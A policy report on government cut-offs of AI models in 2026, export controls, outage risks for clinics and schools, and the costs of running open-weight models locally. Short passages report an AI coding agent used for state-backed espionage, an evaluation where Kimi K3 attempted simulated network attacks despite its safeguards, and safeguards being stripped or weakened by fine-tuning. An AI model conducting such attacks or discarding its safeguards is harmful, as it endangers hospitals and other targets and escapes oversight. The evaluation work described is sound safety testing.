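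On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

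On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and a set of US organisations got that model back. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models.

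Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski add that some businesses had to stop mid-task. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and a hospital that tests software before using it on patients would barely have begun testing it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, and the order did not apply to any other company.

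Allied governments reacted as if the United States had cut off much more access than it had. At the G7 summit in Evian a few days later, President Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist", although he thought it good that Washington recognised the danger of such models. Newsday (2026) reported that he asked governments to cooperate on access and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case they did not. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) said the "kill switch", long a theoretical worry in Europe, was no longer hypothetical.

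The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as free of borders. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat this and similar launches in Brazil and Japan as responses to the US order. The advertising may have been a response, but training a large model takes much longer than a day, so the launches are weak evidence that the order drove anyone to build an alternative.

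The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Other companies now consult the government before a launch. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In August the White House reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. As of mid-October, it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

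### Chips, tiers and a doubtful legal basis

Until June 2026, American controls on AI had dealt mainly with chips. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended the rules to countries that might pass chips on. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered most of the world and divided it into three tiers:

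| Tier | Who was in it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies | Preferential access, with almost no restrictions |
| 2 | Most other countries | Caps on imported computing power |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo | Near-total restriction |

Most poorer countries were in the second tier. The Framework was also the first US rule to control the export of model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the administration's policy since then has been not to enforce it.

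The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Framework, remained in force, and the Commerce Department relied on it for the June order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this surprised lawyers because the department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

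These doubts are of little practical use to a foreign ministry. Anthropic complied on the evening the letter arrived, and the order ended a week after the first lawsuit began. The department also used an "is-informed" letter, which it sends privately to a single company, so the users who lost the service had no published rule to read or challenge.

Chip controls also give more warning. A country in the second tier could have planned around a cap on next year's imports, but Anthropic's customers had no time to plan.

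### Pax Silica and China's means of restricting supply

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). It had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the time Bean wrote *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean mentions criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some people see it as a club whose members could enforce choke points in the supply of chips.

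Membership in Pax Silica gave nobody access to Fable 5. Britain, Japan and Australia had all signed six months before the order, and their citizens lost the model like everyone else. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when the order was still in force. The European Commission may have judged that it needed a secure supply of chips and minerals whatever happened to two models. *AI's Political Impact* offers another explanation for such choices. The signatories tend to depend on the United States for defence and trade far more than it depends on them, and this can influence their choice of technology even if Washington never makes a threat.

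China's greatest leverage comes from raw materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, and it has announced export controls on the materials and a ban on exporting the technology to process them. It suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026. Such controls could delay new hardware, but they would not disable computers already in use, such as a clinic's.

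China could also restrict foreign access to its models. Companies there already have to pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and Compliance Week (2026) argues that Beijing would need to add little to this system to control which models leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might impose such controls if, for example, someone used Chinese models in attacks on Chinese interests. Beijing could then withhold new versions, though people abroad would keep any models they had already downloaded.

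### What the June case proves

The June case shows that a government can make a company withdraw a commercial AI model worldwide within hours, without publishing criteria or exempting allies. It does not show that a clinic's AI tool would have stopped working. The tool in Penda Health's Nairobi trial, for example, ran on GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, which the order did not cover. The US government was worried about the withdrawn model's unusual ability to find weaknesses in software, a concern that gives little reason to switch off a tool for checking nurses' notes.

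A clinic could still lose access for other reasons. Mayer Brown warns that if remote use of a model counts as an export, the same reasoning could apply to many AI services. A government might also cut off a whole country during a war or trade dispute, and the order would probably cover both old and new models.

An order against one small country would also be easier to carry out and keep in place. Suppliers can sort customers by billing address and location far more easily than by nationality, so Americans would keep their service. The June order also locked out American businesses and many of Anthropic's own engineers, which gave people in the United States a reason to want it reversed. Woodward and Rogoyski see American companies' foreign revenue as a further restraint on Washington, but a country whose clinics pay a few hundred thousand dollars a year would hardly restrain it.

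### An outage in a clinic, a school and a payment system

If the tools described earlier stopped for 18 days, Penda's clinicians would still have their records, laboratories and pharmacies. The network sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so clinicians would see about 18,000 without the AI check. The trial's adjusted estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI. At that rate, the outage would cause about 90 extra failures. But for 18,000 patients, the trial's range of uncertainty runs from 234 extra failures to 18 fewer, so the outage might do no harm.

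The calculation assumes that clinicians who lose the tool do as well as those who never had it. They may do better for a while if they learned from its alerts, or worse if they stopped checking their own work. A clinic that had cut jobs for trained staff because of the AI might have to close or send its patients elsewhere.

The schools in Sierra Leone would lose about five of their 16 Gemini lessons. If the gain in mathematics builds up evenly, pupils would miss roughly 0.08 standard deviations of the 0.258 gain, and they could make up some of it later. Teachers could teach an ordinary lesson the same morning. An outage would be more serious if the schools also used the supplier's system to set examinations or store marks, because teachers might have no copy of either.

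A payment system has much less time. Take an invented national system that handles 10 million payments a day, 10,000 of them fraudulent. An AI model checks each payment as it happens and stops 8,000 of the frauds. If the model goes offline, the operator has to choose within seconds:

- It can hold every payment until the model returns, so that shops, wages and hospital bills go unpaid.
- It can let every payment through and accept 8,000 more frauds a day.
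- It can switch to an older set of fixed rules. If these stop 5,000 frauds, the outage costs 3,000 more frauds a day, or 54,000 over 18 days.

The fixed rules are clearly the best choice, but only if they are already running alongside the model. Banks usually check for fraud with specialised models, which the June order did not affect. The example matters more for banks that now let AI agents built on general models make other decisions.

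### The security argument

The American government had a serious reason to worry about models like these. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations, succeeding in only a few cases. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The Brennan Center (2026) warns that attackers could use a model that finds security flaws to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals. Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, said that the June curbs were meant to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

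Poorer countries also have a stake in stopping dangerous models, because their hospitals and ministries often run old systems with few security staff and could be among the first victims. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware campaign against its government. Going without a new chatbot for eighteen days would be worth it to prevent an attack on that scale. Governments also have to act on a possible danger before they can be certain of it, and they can restore a model more easily than they can undo an attack.

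This argument is weak in the June case because the order may have prevented very little. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the only working attack demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also said that government researchers who tested its safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong. The order also applied to users based on their nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is a criminal. Meanwhile, foreign banks and hospitals lost a tool that could have helped them find their own weaknesses.

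Rasser does not dispute that governments need emergency powers. He proposes a US agency, set up by law, that would test such claims and choose a proportionate remedy. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Foreign users could still lose access under such a system, but they could see what might cause a cut-off and prepare for it.

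### Guarantees of access, and what GPS and Galileo suggest about them

Countries that depend on foreign AI can ask for promises of continued access. At Evian, G7 leaders and technology executives discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. The United Arab Emirates has also asked for trusted partners to be included in the process. Rasser suggests that allies could recognise each other's security reviews. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees as one part of a broader strategy.

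A promise of continued access has to come from the government, because a company's contract can't override a legal order. To protect a clinic, the government would need to promise to keep older models available for health care and other essential services, give notice before any non-emergency withdrawal, and name an official who can grant an exemption within a day or two. A guarantee that covers only the newest models for cyber defence, which was the main subject in Europe, would do little for clinics.

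Countries usually have to give something in return for such promises. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get their AI partnership. Richer allies can offer investment or military cooperation, while a small country may have little to offer except its political alignment. Kenya and India were among the guests at some of the Evian discussions, but most developing countries were absent.

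Satellite navigation is a test of whether countries will rely on another government's promise of access. The United States owns GPS and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 1996 it promised the world free access to that signal, and in 2000 it stopped degrading it, but it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its countries were American allies. Russia revived its GLONASS system, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost in the tens of billions of dollars and conclude that such assurances are never fully credible.

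Distrust was only part of the reason Europe built Galileo, because it also wanted its own space industry. But the history does suggest that governments that can afford an alternative won't rely on a promise alone. An alternative can also take a long time to build. Galileo began its first public services in December 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading GPS, and Europe had to rely on American goodwill in the meantime.

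The comparison with satellite navigation is partly encouraging for poorer countries. Most of them never built any satellites, yet a phone in Nairobi can use several navigation systems and will keep working if one fails, because other countries paid for the satellites and the signals are free to receive. An AI application that can switch between models from different countries would offer similar protection. But someone has to pay for every answer from an AI model, and a rival to the leading models needs replacing within months, whereas a satellite lasts for years.

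### Fallbacks that work on the day

A fallback protects a service only against some kinds of order:

| What the order stops | What could still work |
|---|---|
| One model, as in June 2026 | An older model from the same company |
| One company's services | A model from another company in the same country |
| All American AI services to one country | A supplier elsewhere, a downloaded model on a local server, or paper guidelines |
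| Sales of new chips | The chips already installed, until they fail or become too slow |

The June order applied to Anthropic, so Fable 5 disappeared from every cloud at once, and buying it through a second cloud company would not have helped. A downloaded open-weight model would keep working even under an order against the whole country, provided that the local server doesn't depend on a foreign company to keep running. Governments could provide such a server by owning the computers, though this would cost money.

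The fallback also has to be safe before anyone needs it. In the earlier example of two ministries, testing a new model cost $350,000. A ministry that waits for an emergency will have to spend that money while its nurses work without the tool or with an untested one. It can reduce the cost by choosing a simpler backup that handles only the most dangerous conditions. Twice a year, it could switch off the main supplier at a few clinics for a day and record how long the changeover takes, which alerts go missing and whether staff can still find the paper guidelines.

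## Open-weight and small models run locally

A ministry can keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve for an emergency, or use it every day in place of a foreign company's service. Either way, its engineers copy the weights from a public website, load them onto a computer with enough memory and connect the clinics' software to it. The nurses see the same screen as before, but control of the service changes, and how much it changes depends on who owns the computer:

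| | Closed model over an API | Downloaded model on a rented server | Downloaded model on the ministry's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the service | The developer, the cloud company or their governments | The hosting company or its government | The ministry |
| Who receives patients' details | The developer | The hosting company | Nobody outside the ministry |
| Who decides when the version changes | The developer | The ministry | The ministry |
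| Who can retrain the model | The developer, or the ministry through a paid service | The ministry | The ministry |
| Who fixes faults | The developer | The host fixes the machine, the ministry the model | The ministry |

In Sierra Leone, Google changed the model behind its tutor six weeks into a trial. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this stability as a benefit of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But users also have to fix a downloaded model themselves. If an API model gives wrong advice about a malaria drug, its developer can correct it for every customer at once, while a ministry running its own copy has to notice the mistake, change the instructions or retrain the model, and test the result.

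Local hosting is most useful where records must not leave an institution. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model to extract findings from radiology reports. It matched a leading hosted model on that task and ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) describes similar success preparing data from long-running population studies, although the best models needed high-end hardware and people still had to check the code.

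### Adapting a model to local needs

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as local farming advice or text in a neglected language. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes adapting open-weight models to Wolof, a major language of Senegal, with human annotators helping at many stages.

The right to retrain a model doesn't guarantee a good result. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Farmer.Chat, a service from the organisation Digital Green that has answered over 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Agricultural experts corrected the answers to 11,966 questions for the Indian state of Bihar, and the team split the corrections into single facts, such as how much fertiliser to apply and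 when. After training on these facts, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rose from 37% to 52% on a score that combines completeness and accuracy, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B rose only from 24% to 26%.

The best fine-tuned models were therefore closed ones, which OpenAI hosts. If Digital Green left OpenAI, it could take the facts but not the trained models, though the facts may be more valuable. In the same experiments, 12,000 expert-checked examples produced a better model than 62,000 of mixed quality, so the scarce resource was the time of people who know farming in Bihar. A ministry that owns such a collection can reuse it with whatever model it chooses next.

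### What the ministry still depends on

The ministry still needs foreign chips, or a hosting company that has them. It also needs people who can run the system, and they may be harder to find than the hardware. The World Bank reports that fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries have even basic digital skills. Choosing a model is hard for specialists too. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes teams that struggled to tell which model worked best, or whether a new one was worth the effort of switching.

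Users can run later versions of a model locally only if its developer keeps releasing the weights, and developers can stop. Meta became known for open weights with Llama, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only over an API, along with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Licences also differ. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so a ministry should read the terms before building on it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, instead of relying on a download site to stay open.

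### How far open models are behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private-test gap is probably the better guide for a clinic, because developers can prepare a model for a public test but not for one clinic's patients.

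Even a ten-month lag behind closed models may matter little for some tools. GPT-4o, the model in Penda Health's trial, scores 129 on Epoch AI's index. By May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had scored 152 and the best closed model 159. Clinics that want a model as capable as Penda's could therefore choose among several open ones, though none of these has been through a comparable trial.

Open models had mixed results against closed ones in late-2026 tests on medical tasks. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses 25 tasks from biomedical studies published after the models were trained. Given data and software tools, open models passed 70% of the tasks on average and closed models 89%. The best open model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed 81%, fewer than three of the four closed models but more than the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*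 (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.326 for factual accuracy and an OpenAI research system 0.337, a difference too small for the test to detect. However, the open models' training data may have included some of the studies.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the best closed model scored 0.372 on cancer treatment decisions and the best open model scored 0.325. A hospital might still reasonably prefer the open model, because the closed one cost 5.5 times as much to run and more often recommended treatments that were unsafe for the patient.

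*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) finds that several small open models that run on consumer hardware do well on secondary-school science. It tests knowledge of American science standards but doesn't test whether the models can teach. In an older farming evaluation from Bihar, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B scored 39% without fine-tuning, slightly above GPT-4 at 37% and well below the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48%.

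The gap between open and closed models is often wider in African languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), the open-weight Gemma 3 27B scores 79.5 in English, close to GPT-4.1's 81.0. Across 14 African languages, it averages 52.6 and GPT-4.1 averages 67.0. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that models with similar English scores can differ widely in other languages. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on translation involving Ghanaian languages. The best open model averaged 20.9 and the best closed one 26.9, and no model was both good and consistent.

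Kiswahili is an exception, at least for very large models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on the Kiswahili spelling, grammar and vocabulary that a Kenyan primary teacher needs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro got about 96% right, just behind the top model's 98%. The researchers' advisers think a trained teacher would get 80% to 90%. The questions were in English, so a model might do worse when working in Kiswahili.

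### Fitting a model onto a laptop or phone

Developers usually store each parameter of a model in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with nine billion parameters takes up 18 GB, more memory than almost any phone has. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Four bits, for example, can represent only 16 values. If a group of parameters ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, those values can be spaced 0.1 apart, so 0.4137 becomes 0.4. At four bits per parameter, the nine-billion-parameter model shrinks to 4.5 GB. Lelièvre and colleagues add 25% for working memory, bringing the total to about 5.6 GB, and assume a model can use half of a phone's or tablet's memory.

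In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions. The student learns from worked examples that would be expensive to collect from people, but it has fewer parameters than the teacher, so it has less room for facts and rare languages.

Compressing a model often reduces its accuracy only slightly in English. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues (2024) ran more than half a million evaluations of compressed Llama models and found that careful 8-bit compression lowered accuracy by at most 1% to 3%, and that some 4-bit methods did about as well. In other languages, the loss can be larger than automatic tests show. Kelly Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found that a 1.7% average drop in Japanese on automatic tests corresponded to a 16% drop when people judged the answers. A health ministry should therefore have nurses check the compressed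 model in the languages the nurses use.

Distillation can lose much more accuracy. On a competition mathematics test, DeepSeek's full R1 model of January 2025 scored 79.8%. Smaller models distilled from it, with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%.

Lelièvre and colleagues' results by device show why size matters so much in Kiswahili:

| Device | Memory | Largest model that fits | Average score in English | Average score in Kiswahili |
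|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or tablet | 4 to 12 GB | 3.2 to 9.6 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 47% | 24% |
| Workstation with one high-end graphics card | 32 GB | 21.8 billion parameters, at 8 bits | 61% | 41% |
| Data centre | No fixed limit | Any size | 91% | 79% |

The researchers tested almost all the models uncompressed, so the scores on real phones would be lower. The averages also cover only 11 phone and tablet models and four workstation models, some of them old. The best phone-sized model, Qwen3.5 9B, reached 92% in English but 52% in Kiswahili. A slightly larger model, Gemma 4 12B, reached 66% in Kiswahili. By the same memory rule, it would just fit on a 16 GB laptop when compressed to four bits. A school that chose by the English scores would probably pick the wrong model.

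*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks of small specialist models could eventually outdo one giant model and run on phones. The radiology result supports this argument for a narrow task with good training data. The small gain from fine-tuning Llama in Bihar suggests that specialisation won't always make up for a weak starting model.

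### "Small AI" in use

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for affordable tools that run on everyday devices without major digital infrastructure. CSIS's *An Open Door* cites an estimate that small language models use less than a fifth of the energy of large ones.

The best-documented tools mostly recognise images. PlantVillage Nuru, from Pennsylvania State University and agricultural research bodies, uses a phone's camera to diagnose cassava diseases without an internet connection. Latifa Mrisho and colleagues (2020) tested it in East Africa, where it identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time. Government farm advisers were right 40% to 58% of the time, and farmers 18% to 31%. When users checked six leaves per plant, Nuru's accuracy rose to 74% to 88%.

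Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested a battery-powered ultrasound device in Zambia and the United States. Users with no ultrasound training moved the probe across a pregnant woman's abdomen, and AI estimated the age of the pregnancy. The AI's average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for specialists using full-sized machines. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening. Some of this software works offline beside a portable X-ray machine.

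Small tools aren't necessarily open. Much of the X-ray software is proprietary, so a clinic may still need the vendor for a licence and updates even though the software runs offline. Few published evaluations cover chatbots that run entirely on a phone in clinics or schools, and the Kiswahili scores may be one reason.

### When local hosting pays

Local hosting costs less than an API once

monthly requests > (server cost + staff cost) ÷ saving per request

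Penda paid $0.04 per consultation for OpenAI's model. If the ministry instead used a server that costs $2,000 a month, it would break even at 50,000 consultations a month. Singh and colleagues give an actual price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, or $1,460 for a 730-hour month, which lowers the threshold to 36,500. Penda handles roughly 30,000 consultations a month, fewer than either threshold.

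The result depends on staff costs, and the table's assumption of $3,000 a month for an engineer will be too low in some countries and too high in others. The table also includes a cheaper API. In the OpenRouter figures cited earlier, open models cost about an eighth as much as closed ones, so a ministry could perhaps rent an open model from a hosting company for half a cent per consultation.

| Set-up | Monthly cost | Break-even if the API costs $0.04 | Break-even if the API costs $0.005 |
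|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed server, no staff | $2,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| One H100, no staff | $1,460 | 36,500 | 292,000 |
| One H100 and half an engineer's time | $2,960 | 74,000 | 592,000 |
| Two H100s, so that one can fail, and two engineers | $8,920 | 223,000 | 1,784,000 |

The half-cent column is the fairer comparison, because a ministry that finds an open model good enough to run locally could also rent it. Running the model locally with two chips and two engineers would cost the larger of the two invented ministries from earlier, with ten million visits a year, about $57,000 a year more than the half-cent API, or 0.6 cents a visit. The smaller ministry, with two million visits, would pay about $97,000 more, or nearly five cents a visit. The extra money is best understood as paying for protection against a cut-off and for keeping patients' details at home.

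A cheaper middle course is for a ministry to rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Several companies can host the same model, so the ministry could switch between them without retraining its nurses. It could also keep a tested copy on a small server for emergencies. A closed model doesn't allow this because only its developer decides who may sell it.

The calculation depends on using a fairly small model. The large country's visits come to about 1.3 per second in working hours, which one H100 could probably handle. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Under Lelièvre and colleagues' memory rule, it needs about 1,750 GB even at four bits per parameter, or 22 H100s with 80 GB each. Renting them would cost $32,000 a month, not including staff.

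The cost also depends on the language used. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured 20 African languages and found that all need more tokens than English for the same content, with a median of 1.88 times as many on GPT-5. Because of the extra tokens, an API would charge more for each consultation, but a local server would also reach capacity sooner.

The $2 an hour is rent for a chip in someone else's data centre. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, owning it costs $625 a month, plus the rest of the server, electricity and cooling. The total might not be far from the rent, but the ministry has to pay for the machine up front and keep it running through power cuts.

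A whole government would need much more than this. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for sensitive government work and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a national model would add several million, and testing and skilled staff would add tens of millions a year.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150, while OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b scored 141. A country that replaces an American API with a Chinese open model may seem to have swapped one foreign supplier for another.

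The daily service is much less exposed, though. If the ministry runs the model on its own server and blocks outside connections, no patient details reach China and Beijing can't switch it off. If the ministry used DeepSeek's own API instead, it would have the same kind of dependence as before. Either way, the model still reflects its developer's training choices, including how it treats political subjects, which matters more in a history lesson than in a consultation about a fever.

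Access to future versions is less secure. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to Chinese state television, foreigners could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad would be supervised more closely. The closer supervision would therefore apply to copies held abroad, which China can't later cut off as it can online access. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them overseas, so the system doesn't amount to a ban. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

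Washington can affect the supply too. American companies are trying to stop Chinese rivals from distilling their models, and the Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures, together with limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes a serious threat to the companies' methods. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the United States had not banned Chinese open models but was restricting them through procurement bans and technical defences. A ministry that relies on American aid might face similar conditions.

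The best protection is to test a second model from another country. Somide found that Google's Gemma 4 handles African languages with fewer extra tokens than any other model in the comparison. It may be weaker than the best Chinese models, but a clinic could keep using it if the Chinese releases stopped.

### Models that nobody can recall

Criminals can download open models as easily as clinics can. AISI points out that developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model, while developers who release the weights permanently lose these options. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody else can see what they do.

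In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at cyberattacks than the best closed models, but better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

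The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected hospital. But many hospitals are not well protected. The agencies also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users of those models would face these safeguards, whereas anyone can run Kimi K3 without such controls.

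AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. Defenders therefore have about half a year to prepare between an ability appearing in a closed model and reaching open ones, which is very little time for a ministry with old computers and few security staff.

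*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights could still make matters worse. Most countries can't train a leading model. Without open models to download, they would have to send their data to foreign cloud companies and become more dependent on them. Some users would turn to unapproved tools or to suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, also notes that researchers have used companies' paid fine-tuning services to weaken the safeguards of closed models.

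The argument about dependence is strong, but the evidence that users would evade restrictions is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited AI tools, but neither concerns a ban on releasing weights. Restrictions could also cover only the models most useful for attacks. Clinics could keep using the open models that already surpass GPT-4o, so they would lose little at first. The loss would grow if later open models could no longer improve at medicine or teaching without also crossing the limit for cyberattacks.

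Gomes proposes building safeguards into the hardware. Chips would be able to prove what they are running, and large workloads without that proof would be limited. An international body would oversee the system. This could allow wide distribution of weights with some supervision, but it would not cover older chips. If a chip needed outside approval to keep working, whoever gave the approval could shut down a clinic's server by withholding it.

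### Who profits from openness

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in a 2024 Nature article that although openness lets people inspect and reuse AI models, it does not by itself spread power, because large companies still control the computing power, data and development tools. These companies can also benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements, sell the cloud services that open models run on, and use the language of openness to resist regulation.

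The lobbying over open weights in July 2026 fits this account. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM were among the companies that signed a joint statement in favour of open weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out servers for them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to closed models, did not sign, and in the same week pressed officials in Washington to act against Chinese open models.

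A company can profit from an open model without being able to switch it off. If a ministry runs Google's Gemma on its own server, Nvidia has already been paid for the chips, and Google has no account to close. If the ministry rents the server from Microsoft, it pays Microsoft every month and Microsoft can end the service, but the ministry can move the same model to another host.

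## Publicly owned and shared computing, data and models

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, examples in local languages to adapt it, and engineers to maintain it. Few ministries in poorer countries can afford all of these alone. But a government can provide them once for the whole country, and several governments can share the cost.

### Subsidised computing in India

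India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years. According to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*, 44% of the budget goes to computing, 2% to shared datasets and 0.2% to work on safe and trustworthy AI. An arm of the electronics and IT ministry runs the programme.

India's government buys few chips itself. Private companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta bid to supply computing time on their own machines. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for that time, and the government subsidises it. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports a subsidy of 100% for training foundation models and 40% for other work. Officials advertise a price of ₹65 (less than $1) an hour, but this applies to weaker chips. An Nvidia H100 cost ₹153 an hour before the subsidy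 in a May 2025 price list, according to the analysis site veda.ng.

India's AI mission offers more than 38,000 GPUs, but most seem to be idle. veda.ng cites a press report of a letter from the mission to its suppliers, according to which the suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, 12,638 had been assigned to users, and only 7,418 were in use, or 22% of those committed. Funding has also been slow. By February 2026 the mission had received ₹401 crore, under 4% of its five-year budget. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts computing subsidies alone at over ₹1,100 crore, but it may be counting subsidies that officials had approved and not yet paid.

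By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU-hours, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs together could supply that in about ten days. The 9.3 million total probably leaves out the largest users, because the start-up Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

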